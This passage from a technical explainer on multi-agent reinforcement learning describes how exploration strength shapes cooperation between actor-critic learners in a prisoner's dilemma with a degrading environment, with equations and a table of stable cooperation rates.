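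These percentages are shares of runs at a given moment, whereas Meylahn and Schäfer measure shares of time within a run. The two should agree once the process is stationary, because the probability of finding a run in a given state then equals the fraction of time the run spends there over the long run. While the share of cooperative runs is still rising, it understates how much the learners will eventually cooperate.

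More exploration did not always help. Barfuss and Meylahn found little cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.3, and slower learning at 0.03 than at intermediate rates. They also found that changing the batch size had no consistent effect, but in the coordination game of *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, learners that began by defecting switched to cooperation sooner with smaller batches, which produce larger fluctuations.

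### When exploration removes an equilibrium

Enough exploration can also remove an equilibrium, as it removes mutual A from the coordination game. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' actions affect their environment. In the prosperous state, a player that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 5. If either player defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers. It has a 5 per cent chance of recovering each period.

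The learners are actor–critic learners, which store the probabilities of their actions separately from the estimates of the actions' values. A parameter η sets the strength of exploration. Let z be the logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. When learning is slow, z follows

dz/dt = D − ηz,

where D is the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. A learner's existing preference therefore fades at rate η unless a difference in value keeps renewing it. At rest, z equals D/η, which is the same as Boltzmann exploration at temperature η.

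Geng and colleagues examine four levels of exploration at a discount factor of 0.9. Solving their equations for two identical players gives the following stable probabilities of cooperating in the prosperous state.

| Exploration strength η | Stable probabilities of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

At η = 0.5, the outcome depends on where the learners begin. At η = 1.5, Geng and colleagues find that learners end up cooperating from every starting point that gives each action some chance. Cooperating is worthwhile if the partner cooperates more than about 48 per cent of the time, because the prosperous state then lasts long enough to be worth protecting. With this much exploration, learners cannot prefer defecting strongly enough to keep cooperation below that level. Once cooperation rises above it, the value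 of cooperating leads them to cooperate still more. At η = 5.5, exploration also prevents a strong preference for cooperating, and the learners choose almost at random.

These equations, like the differential equation for memoryless learners, do not give stationary shares when there are two resting points, as at η = 0.5 and η = 3. At η = 1.5 there is only one resting point, and small fluctuations should leave the learners near it.

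A vanishing-exploration analysis would start from both resting points and determine which one prevails, but at η = 1.5 the defecting one does not exist. The effect of exploration is also not monotonic. Moving from weak to intermediate exploration makes cooperation the only outcome here, whereas in Meylahn and Schäfer's formula more exploration always raises the discount factor needed for cooperation.
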